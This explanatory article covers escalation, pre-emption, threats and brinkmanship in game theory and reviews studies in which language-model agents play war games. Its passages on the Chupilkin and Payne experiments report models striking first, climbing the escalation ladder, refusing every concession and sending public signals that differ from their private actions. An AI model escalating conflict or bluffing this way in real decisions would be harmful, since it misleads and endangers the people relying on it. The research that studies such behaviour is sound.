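# Escalation and first-strike restraint in AI agents playing strategic games

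## What do restraint and escalation mean in a strategic game?

A first strike is the first attack in a conflict, or the first crossing of a specified threshold, such as the use of a nuclear weapon. Escalation is an action more forceful than anything either side has done so far. Strategists have argued about both since the early Cold War, drawing on history, mathematics and games between people. More recently, researchers have run games with AI agents as the players. Here, an AI agent is an AI system that chooses a player's moves, usually a large language model. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

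Some of these agents avoid starting a fight but end up in one when the game puts them under pressure. Others attack in the opening round. Holding fire has no downside in some games and loses the match in others, so these choices don't show whether a model is peaceful or aggressive unless we also consider the game.

### One choice, two games

In the technical sense, a game is any situation in which somebody can do well only by anticipating how others will respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a traveller choosing among three bridges across a river. If the only dangers are falling rocks at one bridge and cobras at another, the traveller just has to weigh the odds, because rocks and cobras don't anticipate the traveller's choice. The situation becomes a game if an armed pursuer on the far bank is choosing which bridge to watch, because the traveller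 and the pursuer must each anticipate what the other will do.

A player is whoever makes choices in the game. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. In the simplest games only the order counts, so a payoff of 4 is better than a payoff of 2, but not twice as good. A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. An outcome is an equilibrium when every player's move is a best response to everyone else's. It is stable because nobody gains by changing course alone, as W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, as the first table shows.

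Take two players, A and B. Each must choose "attack" or "hold back" without knowing the other's choice. That gives four outcomes, and each player ranks them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A's rank comes first in each cell. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best thing that can happen to a player is to attack alone:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
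| **A attacks** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back too and 4 for attacking. If B attacks, A gets 1 for holding back and 2 for attacking. Attacking is therefore A's best response to anything B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to attack and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This game, the prisoner's dilemma, is older than the story it is named after, in which two arrested robbers each do better by confessing whatever the other does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. They worked at the RAND Corporation, which had hired mathematicians to think about military strategy.

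Now swap the top two ranks, so that mutual peace beats attacking alone. The result is the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can slip away and catch a hare:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A attacks** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a player's best response is to hold back if its rival holds back and to attack if its rival attacks. The game therefore has two equilibria, and both players prefer the peaceful one. A player has reason to attack only if it doubts that the other will hold back. How much doubt is enough depends on the sizes of the payoffs, which a ranking of the outcomes doesn't show.

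Restraint can therefore mean different things in different games. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that holds back gives up a certain gain, so its reason must lie outside the payoff table, perhaps in concern for the rival's welfare or a habit from training. In the stag hunt, holding back requires only trust that the other player will do the same. The reasons for attacking also differ. An agent has nothing extra to win by attacking in the stag hunt, so it attacks either because it expects to be attacked, which makes the move pre-emptive, or because it has misread the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, an attack could come from greed or pre-emption, and the move alone doesn't show which.

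In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models play 320 games of "attack" or "do nothing". The paper calls the game a security dilemma, a situation in which what one side does for its own safety makes the other less safe. However, the prompt ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, with attacking alone at the top. In any one round, an agent therefore does better by attacking even if it is certain of its rival's good intentions, whereas the term "security dilemma" suggests that both players would settle for peace if they could trust each other.

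Repetition can give an agent a reason to keep the peace in that game. An attack ends the game, and an agent that expects many more peaceful rounds may value them above one successful attack. But the prompt ranks the four outcomes without specifying whether payoffs add up across rounds, so an agent could reasonably treat it as a ranking of how the whole game ends.

Restraint can also depend on whether one player sees the other's move before choosing. Moves are simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one chose months earlier. They are sequential when the later player has seen the earlier move, as in chess. Taking turns solves the stag hunt. If the first player holds back, the second sees this and does best by holding back too, so the first can safely show restraint. Taking turns doesn't help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, because the second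 player would exploit the first's restraint. The first player expects this and attacks.

### How a language model becomes a player

A language model takes in text and returns text, so the experimenter has to turn the game into a prompt and each reply into a move. Chupilkin's prompt is a few lines long. It tells the model that it is one of two agents, that the number of periods is unknown, that it must pick one of two actions, and that any attack ends the game. It then lists the four outcomes in order of preference. The model replies with separate fields for its action, message and reasoning. The program collects both agents' replies before it resolves the round, so the moves are simultaneous.

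The model doesn't remember earlier rounds, so any information it is meant to retain has to be included in the next prompt. Chupilkin's agents are given their own past actions, messages and reasoning. They aren't told the rival's moves, but they hardly need to be, because an attack by either side would have ended the game.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses a much larger game, a nuclear crisis between two fictional powers that can last 40 turns. The models choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, based on the escalation ladder that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The actions are described in words, without numbers, so the models have to work out for themselves which are more forceful. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the rival's next move, and then picks a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Its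 prompt includes the rival's signals and actions from the last five turns, as well as a slower-fading record of any time the rival took nuclear action far beyond what it had signaled.

An experimenter can also let the model write its orders in free text instead of choosing from a menu. This gives the agent a wider range of actions, but someone then has to judge whether its orders count as restraint or escalation.

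Chupilkin and Payne both keep the models' written rationales, which should be read with some caution. A rationale is also text the model generates, and it may reflect what produced the choice or be a plausible account of a choice that came about some other way. Chupilkin's prompt lists the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that follows that order commits to its move before it writes any justification, unless it did some hidden reasoning beforehand. Chupilkin warns against treating the rationales as a view into a mind, but still describes them as the considerations agents had in view "immediately before choosing", which seems generous given the order of the fields.

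Payne's models write an assessment and a forecast before choosing an action, and both go word for word into the decision prompt, so the reasoning could influence the action. Payne finds signs that it did. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 described a limit on how far it would escalate, and its actions stayed within it. There is also evidence against such an influence, since in games without a deadline OpenAI's GPT-5.2 repeatedly described its worsening position accurately but still chose restraint. A firmer test would be to alter the written reasoning and see whether the action changed.

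### Four kinds of conduct

The word "restraint" tends to cover four separate questions about an agent: whether it strikes first, whether it answers a rival's move with equal force, whether it answers with greater force, and whether it ever concedes (gives up something at stake).

What counts as restraint or escalation can vary widely, as an invented crisis shows. Two countries, Arden and Belmar, take turns on a ladder of nine rungs: 0 is troops in barracks, 1 a protest, 2 sanctions, 3 troops at the border, 4 shelling, 5 air strikes, 6 invasion, 7 missiles on the capital and 8 nuclear use. Rungs 4 and above are attacks.

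| Turn | Country | What happens | Rung | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden | Sends troops to the border for an exercise | 3 | Escalates without attacking |
| 2 | Belmar | Sends troops too; one gun crew opens fire without orders | 3 intended, 4 in effect | Means to match |
| 3 | Arden | Bombs the battery and a nearby air base | 5 | Exceeds |
| 4 | Belmar | Bombs two of Arden's air bases | 5 | Matches |
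| 5 | Arden | Invades the border province | 6 | Exceeds |
| 6 | Belmar | Fires missiles at Arden's capital | 7 | Exceeds |

Neither government chose to attack a country that had left it alone. An observer who checks only for first-mover restraint, meaning that a player does not strike first, would pass both governments, or would fail Belmar for shelling that nobody ordered. Yet the crisis climbs to one rung below nuclear use. After the stray shelling, every escalation happens on turns 3, 5 and 6, when one side responds with more force than it received. If both sides had matched each other from turn 3 on, they would have traded shellfire at rung 4 until the end. That would still have been a war, though a much smaller one, and ending it would have required one side to respond with less force than it received.

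Payne's simulation includes accidental escalation. When a model picks an action at the nuclear level, even just a nuclear signal, there is a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program will move the action one to three rungs up the escalation ladder. Only the side whose action was changed learns that it was an accident.

An agent can also reduce violence without conceding anything it is fighting over. Eight of Payne's 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures up to surrender, and no model chose any of them across 21 games. The models did sometimes lower the level of violence. The mildest option they chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

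A game's design determines which of these questions it can answer. Chupilkin's game ends with the first attack, so no agent can retaliate and the game measures only first-mover restraint. If both agents attack in the same period, both have struck first. Payne's game allows all four kinds of conduct, but because moves are simultaneous, "matching" can mean matching either the rival's last move or the move the model predicts the rival is about to make. Payne explicitly asked for the second comparison and required each model to explain why it was acting below, at or above its own forecast.

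### What makes restraint costly

Competitive pressure is any feature of a game that makes restraint expensive. Chupilkin and Payne between them supply most of the forms that matter:

- A goal of winning. In Payne's race for mineral deposits, whoever holds more territory at the deadline takes the whole concession and the other side gets nothing.
- Scoring that favours the more forceful move. In all of Payne's scenarios territory shifts each turn towards the side that chose the higher action, broadly in proportion to the gap. Exceeding the rival pays, and holding back against a rival who climbs loses ground.
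- A losing position, above all when defeat is intolerable. One scenario equates defeat with the overthrow of the government and the imprisonment or execution of its leaders.
- A deadline. Payne's run from 12 to 20 turns. Chupilkin told some agents that there would be exactly ten periods. In a known last round there is no future peace left to protect.
- More rivals. Chupilkin added a third agent in some games, and an agent that holds back then suffers its worst outcome if either of the others attacks.
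- An advantage to striking first. The prompt for Payne's first-strike scenario has the side that strikes first probably surviving and the side that hesitates facing annihilation. It adds that success requires decisive nuclear action, which comes close to an instruction.
- An audience. In another scenario allies are watching, and backing down in this dispute will cost the player support elsewhere.

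Chupilkin changed one feature at a time, so the changed feature is the obvious candidate cause of any difference in how often agents attack. Payne's scenarios combine several features, such as the deadline, threat to national survival and premium on speed in the first-strike crisis. Payne acknowledges that the effect of a deadline cannot be fully separated from the story that comes with it.

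## Why would a player that prefers peace attack first?

A player can strike first without wanting anything its rival has. It may expect an attack and hope to strike before its rival does, which is pre-emption. Or it may expect to grow weaker and prefer a war now to the terms it would have to accept later, which is preventive war. Both can happen without malice or a mistake, though mistakes make both more likely.

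### The burglar downstairs

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether fear alone could push two players into a fight that neither wants, even if both understand their situation. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and each further guess about the other's thinking seems to add a reason to fire.

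When Schelling turned this into a model of two careful calculators, the compounding disappeared. Let peace be worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack h, falling victim to one −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. As long as h is below 1, both players like peace best. Now add a probability P that the rival will attack even though it shouldn't, because it is irrational, because its real preferences are different, or because somebody launches its forces by accident. A player whose rival intends to hold back has two options:

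- Holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph.
- Attacking is worth (1 − P)h.

Holding back is better whenever P, the chance of an irrational attack, is less than 1 − h. With h at 0.5 and P at 20 per cent, restraint is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4. Both players know this, so neither needs to fear that the other will attack out of fear. If one player's P is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence, the first player expects this and attacks too, and both get 0. Fear therefore either leaves the original risk of attack unchanged or makes an attack certain.

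Schelling got the same all-or-nothing result when the players moved in turn, but he also found that a small risk on every turn adds up. If the rival has 14 turns to come and a 5 per cent chance of attacking irrationally on each, the chance of at least one such attack is 51 per cent. This is over the limit of 50 per cent, so whoever moves first attacks at once. A longer game is more dangerous here because every turn brings another chance of an irrational attack, while the reward for peace comes only once, at the end.

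These results assume that both players know the two probabilities, know that the other knows them, and always pick the better option. Frightened people don't behave like that. If fear makes the householder more likely to shoot, and the burglar can see the householder's hands shaking, each one's fear increases the other's and the danger does rise gradually. Schelling also found a way this can happen between rational players. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A country that fears an attack has good reason to act on weaker evidence. That produces more false alarms, which gives its rival good reason to do the same. Both sides end up worse off than if they had agreed on less sensitive alarms. If they are equally likely to attack on purpose, and must have identical systems, they would do best with no alarms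 at all.

A program usually chooses a language model's words at random from the likelier candidates, so the same prompt can produce restraint in one run and an attack in the next. A more alarming prompt could therefore raise the chance of an attack gradually, as alarm may do in a nervous householder, instead of triggering one at a fixed threshold.

### Precautions that look like threats

Schelling took the initial suspicion as given. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained how it can arise between two sides that want only to be safe. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that big could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. Other countries armed in response, which made Britain less safe. This is the spiral model, in which, according to *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the interaction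 between states seeking security fuels competition and strains their relations.

Jervis argued that two linked failures of empathy make spirals worse. A government doesn't see that its own weapons look threatening, and it assumes that its rival knows they are defensive, so it takes any protest from the rival as proof of bad intentions. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, defended NATO in a way that would make any Soviet objection count against the Soviet Union. He told a Senate committee that NATO was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that a country claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them.

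Better understanding would help with a spiral that feeds on misperception, but not if each side's weapons really did endanger the other. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "spiral model" only for the first kind of conflict and distinguish it from "tragic spirals", which come from security competition itself. Empathy also has risks. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s, who had learned from the First World War to look for insecurity behind aggression, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

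A spiral makes an attack seem more likely, but whether that leads to pre-emption depends on what each side believes a first strike can achieve. In the summer of 1914, Europe's armies believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation and gain an irreversible lead, so they were under strong pressure to move first. Its navies saw no such advantage, because mines, submarines and coastal forts protected a fleet in port. The same countries in the same crisis therefore sent their armies forward and kept their navies on the defensive. Trenches and machine guns soon showed that the armies were wrong, but their belief had already shaped their decision to attack.

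A player that prefers peace may also attack first because it is vulnerable. In the stag hunt, a hunter who will starve without food today may go after the hare despite trusting the others and preferring venison. A country that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does, which in effect turns a simultaneous choice into a sequential one. A country can also reduce its rival's fear of attack by reassuring it. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet Union could not successfully attack the United States, so Washington had no reason to attack first.

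### Promises that neither side can rely on

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war destroys things both sides value, there should always be some division of the prize that both prefer to fighting. Sometimes they fail to find it because each hides its strength or bluffs about its resolve, including by making threats. But they can also fail when they know everything about each other, if neither can trust the other to keep the deal, which Fearon called a commitment problem.

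Fearon's example is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. For countries, the temptation depends on how much a first strike improves the odds. Suppose two countries, A and B, are dividing a prize worth 1. A wins a war with probability f if it strikes first and s if it strikes second, and fighting costs them cA and cB. A won't accept less than f − cA, because it could get that by attacking. B won't let A have more than s + cB. No peaceful division satisfies both if

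f − s > cA + cB

If each player would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, and has a 55 per cent chance of winning by striking first and a 45 per cent chance by striking second, any split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55 of the prize keeps the peace. If the chances are 70 and 30 per cent, A demands at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.4, so no split keeps the peace.

Fearon doubted that this extreme case explains many real wars. Even in 1914, when leaders exaggerated the advantage of striking first, they had been living at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought a first-strike advantage more plausibly leaves fewer deals that both sides would accept, so other problems are more likely to make negotiations fail. He was even more sceptical about pre-emption in a stag hunt, since two governments should be able to resolve that problem by talking. In a footnote, he credited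 Schelling with the idea that reciprocal fear might prevent this, and cited a later argument that rational adversaries face no such dynamic. Schelling had already largely reached that conclusion through his own calculations, with faulty warning systems as the main exception.

Preventive war is a commitment problem that arises over time. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so the whole prize is worth 10. A rising country has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 70 per cent chance from next year on. War would reduce its declining rival's payoff by 1.

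If the declining country fights now, it expects 70 per cent of 10, minus 1, which is 6. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole prize. From next year the rising country will demand 0.8 a year, the most its rival would give up without a fight. The remaining 0.2 a year is worth 1.8 today, so waiting brings at most 2.8 and the declining country attacks. If the rising country's chances were going up only to 33 per cent, waiting could be worth 6.13 and a deal would still be possible. Fearon's general condition for an attack is

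δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising country's chances now and later, c is the declining country's cost of war, and δ is the weight of each year relative to the one before.

The declining country in this example fights because it fears the peace it would have to live with later, even though nobody expects an invasion. The rising country would gladly promise to be moderate, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was strong. It might even benefit from giving up some of its new strength. Fearon's account doesn't depend on misjudgement, but *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) adds that pessimism about the future can distort judgement about the present, because leaders who can't bear the alternative may convince themselves that they can win now. Japan's leaders overestimated their chances in 1941, though Jervis thinks they might have attacked anyway, because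 peace meant giving up control of China, which they equated with national ruin.

Powell (2006) argues that preventive and pre-emptive wars share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, which happens over time in preventive war and results from striking first in pre-emptive war.

### How much trust does restraint need?

In a repeated game, we can calculate how much trust restraint requires. Suppose a player gets 3 points for each peaceful round, 5 for attacking alone, 1 if both players attack, and 0 for holding back while its rival attacks. The game ends at the first attack, as in Chupilkin's experiment. After a peaceful round, it continues with probability δ. The rival holds back with probability p in every round.

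Let V be the value of holding back for good. In the first round there is a probability p of peace, which brings 3 and a δ chance of facing the same situation again. Otherwise the player gets nothing. So

V = p(3 + δV), which gives V = 3p / (1 − δp)

Attacking now yields 5 with probability p and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 4p. We can ignore plans to wait a few rounds and then attack, because each peaceful round leaves the player exactly where it started. If waiting is worthwhile in one round, it is worthwhile in every round.

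With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.6, restraint is worth 3.91 and attacking 3.4, so a player that thinks its rival has a 40 per cent chance of attacking in any given round should still hold back. Attacking becomes the better choice when p falls below about 0.54.

Adding a second rival makes attacking the better choice, even though the player's preferences are the same and neither rival is more aggressive than before. If the two rivals decide independently, both hold back with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Restraint is then worth 1.60 and attacking 2.44. Each rival would have to hold back about 74 per cent of the time to make restraint worthwhile.

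| Chance that the game continues (δ) | Break-even p, one rival | Break-even p for each of two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Almost 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

If δ is 0.4 or lower, restraint isn't worthwhile even with a perfectly trustworthy rival. A long future reduces the trust required, but not below one half, because a rival that may attack in any round will probably end the game long before the later rounds are played.

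The two-rival result depends heavily on the rivals choosing independently. Two copies of one model that receive the same prompt may well choose alike. If they always did, the chance that both hold back would stay at 0.6, and restraint would still be the better choice. The result also assumes that payoffs add up over rounds and that a rival's p stays the same whatever has happened so far.

A small change in the payoffs can also reverse the decision. If the victim of an unanswered attack loses 1 instead of getting 0, the value of restraint against a single rival falls from 3.91 to 3.04. Attacking still brings 3.4, so the player should attack. This illustrates Jervis's point about vulnerability.

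Fearon argued that no amount of repetition can help his gunslingers, because the victim of a successful ambush isn't around to retaliate. The victim in the threshold game can't retaliate either, but restraint can still be the better choice because the game assumes that the attacker also receives nothing in later rounds. With δ = 0.9, lasting peace is worth 30 and a successful attack only 5. If the attacker went on collecting 5 a round after eliminating its rival, the attack would be worth 50, and no degree of trust or patience would make peace the better choice. An experimenter who tells a model only that the game ends after an attack hasn't specified whether the winner keeps collecting.

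So far p has been only the player's own estimate. If the rival is making the same calculation, the choice between lasting restraint and an immediate attack becomes a stag hunt. Two players who both hold back get 30 each, a lone attacker gets 5, two attackers get 1 each, and a lone victim gets 0. Peace and immediate war are both equilibria. Jervis thought the prisoner's dilemma could be analysed much like a stag hunt once the players expect to repeat it indefinitely.

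### Ten known rounds

This changes if both players know when the game will end. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but there are exactly ten rounds and no other uncertainty. In round ten there are no later rounds to lose, so attacking is better whatever the rival does, and both attack. Both players know this in round nine, so peace in that round is worth 3 now and 1 in round ten, a total of 4, while attacking alone brings 5. If the rival attacks in round nine, attacking back brings 1 and holding back brings 0. So both attack in round nine. That makes peace in round eight worth 4 as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Both players therefore attack in round one and get 1 each, when ten rounds of peace would have brought each of them 30.

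This reasoning is called backward induction. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, where play continues after a betrayal, it works with any payoffs that fit the prisoner's dilemma. In a game that ends at the first attack, it also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. An early attacker gives up the 1 it would have got in the following round, so attacking alone must pay over 1 more than peace. Here it pays 2 more. If attacking alone paid only 3.5, peace in round nine would be worth more, at 4, counting the 1 from round ten. Attacking would then no longer be the best response to a peaceful rival, and the induction would stop there, even though the ranking of the four outcomes is unchanged. Chupilkin's prompt gives only the ranking, so telling an agent that there are ten periods doesn't by itself make attacking in period one the logical choice.

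Backward induction also relies on strong assumptions about what the players know. Each must be rational, know the payoffs and which round is last, know that the other knows, know that the other knows that it knows, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

### A little doubt

A small failure of common knowledge can undo the argument. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game in which one player allows a small chance that its rival can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The rival is almost certainly an ordinary self-interested player, but betraying a cooperating partner would reveal this, and both players would then betray each other and earn nothing more. As long as enough rounds remain, the rival does better to behave as a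 tit-for-tat player would. Its partner does well to cooperate until the first betrayal, since this earns a lot if the rival really is a tit-for-tat player and leads to only one bad round if it isn't. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any betrayal has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game.

The proof guarantees little in a short game. In a game where mutual cooperation is worth 1, betraying a cooperator 1.5, being betrayed −1 and mutual betrayal 0, a 10 per cent chance that the rival is a tit-for-tat player guarantees that a rival of another type will imitate one, but only while more than 72 rounds remain. The paper calls its bounds loose. With the same payoffs and a rival that is certainly a tit-for-tat player, one bound allows for ten rounds with betrayals when there should be only one.

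In the ten-round attack game, suppose the rival either never attacks first, with probability q, or attacks in round one. A player that holds back for nine rounds and attacks in the tenth scores 32 against the peaceful rival and 0 against the aggressive one. Attacking at once scores 5 against the peaceful rival and 1 against the aggressive one. Waiting is better on average if 32q > 1 + 4q, so q only has to exceed 1/28, or just under 4 per cent. If the aggressive rival would wait until round two, q has to exceed 2/29, about 7 per cent, because attacking in round one would catch that rival off guard.

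That is far below the 54 per cent that the threshold game required. Most of the difference comes from the kind of uncertainty. Here the rival is one of two types, and a peaceful first round is good evidence of which. In the threshold game the danger is new every round, and a rival with a 60 per cent chance of holding back each time has only a 1 per cent chance of doing so nine times in a row. An agent that considers what type of rival it faces can therefore have good reason to wait, while one that considers only the rival's next move has reason to attack.

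The kind of doubt also matters. Schelling's players feared that a rival might attack when it shouldn't, and enough of that fear leads to war. Schelling noted in passing that the opposite possibility, such as a burglar who may have forgotten to load the gun, would probably calm the situation. Kreps and colleagues showed that this second kind of doubt can support cooperation in a repeated game. But if the players suspect only that a rival might enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, cooperation requires both sides to have that suspicion, and even then constant betrayal is also a possible equilibrium.

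In the tit-for-tat version, nobody has to be fooled. Suppose the partner knows that the rival is an ordinary player, but the rival isn't sure that the partner knows. The rival keeps up the act in the hope of deceiving its partner, and the partner pretends to be deceived, because both profit from it. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues directly in an experiment, and it appeared to predict play well.

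## How do threats and brinkmanship work, and when do they fail?

The players in the last section could only attack or hold back, but adversaries usually talk first, and they often make threats. The advantage of a threat that works is that the threatener never has to carry it out. But carrying out a threat severe enough to frighten a rival would often badly hurt the threatener too, and a rival that sees this may ignore the threat.

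### Why Belmar takes the island

Suppose Arden and Belmar, the invented countries from the nine-rung crisis, both claim an island that Arden holds. Arden threatens war if Belmar lands troops there. Arden's payoff would be -6 if it lost the island and -10 if it went to war. Once Belmar's troops are ashore, Arden can only accept the loss or fight and do worse, so it does nothing. Belmar foresees this and lands. War would hurt Belmar too, but that doesn't deter Belmar because it doesn't expect Arden to fight.

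If Arden had stood to lose only 4 from a war, it would simply have been using the threat to tell Belmar what it was going to do anyway. Schelling was more interested in the harder case, where the threatener has no reason, before or after the rival acts, to carry out the threat, but has a reason to bind itself beforehand. Binding oneself in this way, called commitment, means removing or penalising some of one's own later options so that others can rely on a threat or promise.

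Schelling explained the idea with a legal doctrine, the "last clear chance". Before a crash, one driver may still be able to prevent it after the other no longer can. If a driver speeds up until he can't stop, and the other driver sees this, the other has the last clear chance to avoid a collision and has to yield. Giving up options can also help in negotiations. If a law forbids a government from making a concession, and the legislature won't reconvene in time to change it, the government's negotiating partners know that it can't concede.

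The rival has to learn of the commitment before acting, and the commitment must leave no way out. If Arden threatens war over any "serious" violation, both countries will want to agree afterwards that the violation wasn't serious. Schelling recommended tying threats to visible acts and dividing them into a series of smaller threats. For example, someone protecting a dog from a man who wants to kick it could threaten a modest penalty for each step he takes towards it. The early penalties are easy to impose, and imposing them makes the later ones believable. But the other side can use small steps too. If Arden has only one enormous punishment available, Belmar can advance a little at a time and never do anything that seems to deserve it.

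Making a rival undo an action is harder than deterring the action. A driver can block a road by parking across it and leaving others to decide whether to hit him. If another car is already parked there, he has to move it by setting up a collision that only its driver can prevent. Schelling called this second kind of threat compellent, and thought it often has to start hurting both sides immediately and stop only when the rival complies.

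A threat also implies a promise that the punishment won't come if the rival gives in, and that promise needs its own commitment. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would release his victim if the victim could guarantee his silence. One desperate solution is for the victim to confess something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

### What a signal costs

Game theorists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, whether or not it is true. Arden can announce that it will fight for the island whether or not it would, so Belmar learns little from the announcement.

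*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signals that leaders can send. They can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a penalty that applies only if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard the threat. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops.

If Arden's president makes a public pledge that adds 5 to what Arden loses by backing down, Arden now loses 11 by giving up the island but still loses only 10 by going to war. Arden will therefore fight, so Belmar should stay away. Spending 7 on mobilisation doesn't change Arden's choice in the same way, because that money is gone whether Arden fights or not.

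But the spending can still show Belmar whether Arden would fight for the island. If Arden would give the island up, scaring Belmar off saves it only 6, so it wouldn't spend 7 to mobilise. If Arden values the island at 20, it would fight, so scaring Belmar off saves it the 10 that a war would cost. Arden has reason to mobilise only if it would fight, so Belmar can infer from the mobilisation that it would. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either type of signal.

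Tying hands is also dangerous, because if both presidents make public pledges, each may find retreat worse than war. Slantchev argues that military moves sink costs and tie hands at the same time, which blurs the distinction between the two. The general idea of costly signaling has some experimental support. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek tested Fearon's two kinds of signal and two others, and found that all four could improve credibility when the costs were high.

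In Payne's nuclear simulation, the models could send public signals without penalty, and a signal could influence a rival only through the sender's record of doing what it announced. The models were therefore free to bluff.

### Ladders and firebreaks

Kahn's original escalation ladder had 44 rungs. Its main use is to show that war involves a series of decisions. A government that would never consider starting a nuclear war can still take steps towards one, each a little more forceful than the last.

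A firebreak is a gap between rungs that both sides recognise as a change in kind. The name comes from the strip of bare ground that stops a forest fire. The best-known firebreak separates conventional from nuclear weapons. "No nuclear weapons" is an easier limit to keep than "no more than twelve small ones", because anyone who accepts twelve can be persuaded to accept thirteen. Schelling noticed the same thing in wage bargaining, where it is hard to seem immovable on a figure that isn't round, such as $2.07 and a fraction.

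A side has escalation dominance if it can credibly threaten to move the fight to a higher rung, where its rival would do worse. Suppose Belmar is winning an artillery duel at rung 4, but Arden has a much stronger air force. Arden can move to air strikes at rung 5, and Belmar must then either lose at that rung or invade at rung 6. If Arden would also win at rung 6, Belmar is better off stopping at rung 4.

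This reasoning is hard to apply near the top of a nuclear ladder, where each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a full attack and nobody wins. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, notes that some Cold War analysts considered escalation dominance inconsistent with that situation. He suggests that part of the idea can be kept, because a side that expects to win at its present rung would like to reduce the risk that events get out of control. Schelling had already described how the side losing a limited war may want to increase that risk.

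### Chicken and the brink

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Take the table for the prisoner's dilemma and swap the bottom two ranks, so that a collision is worse than giving way alone:

| Chicken | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, each driver's best response is the opposite of what the other does. The game has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other wins, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. A driver who is sure the other will drive on should swerve, whereas in a stag hunt a player that expects an attack should attack. A driver can therefore gain by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other can see it, but if both do this at once, they crash.

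A nuclear power can't easily copy the driver who throws out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because few people would believe that it had arranged its own certain destruction over an island. Schelling's answer was to threaten a risk of disaster, which he called a "threat that leaves something to chance". If two people are in a rowboat and one says "row, or I'll drown us both", the threat isn't believable, but starting to rock the boat is more persuasive because it might tip over even though neither person wants it to.

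Schelling pictured the brink in brinkmanship as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down. A climber on it may fall despite trying not to, and drag down the rival roped to him. His threat would be less convincing at a cliff edge, where he could stand safely and choose whether to jump.

A government can't raise the risk of war just by announcing that it has gone from 2 to 7 per cent. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as sending more troops, introducing new weapons or taking on a headstrong ally. Schelling's ideal device was a box containing a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and might start a total war. Its owner couldn't switch it off until the rival complied. The daily risk has to be small, because the box might go off while the rival is preparing to give in. A small risk also makes mistakes less dangerous. If the rival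 turns out to be unable to comply, both sides will probably still survive a threat that carries a one-in-twenty chance of war.

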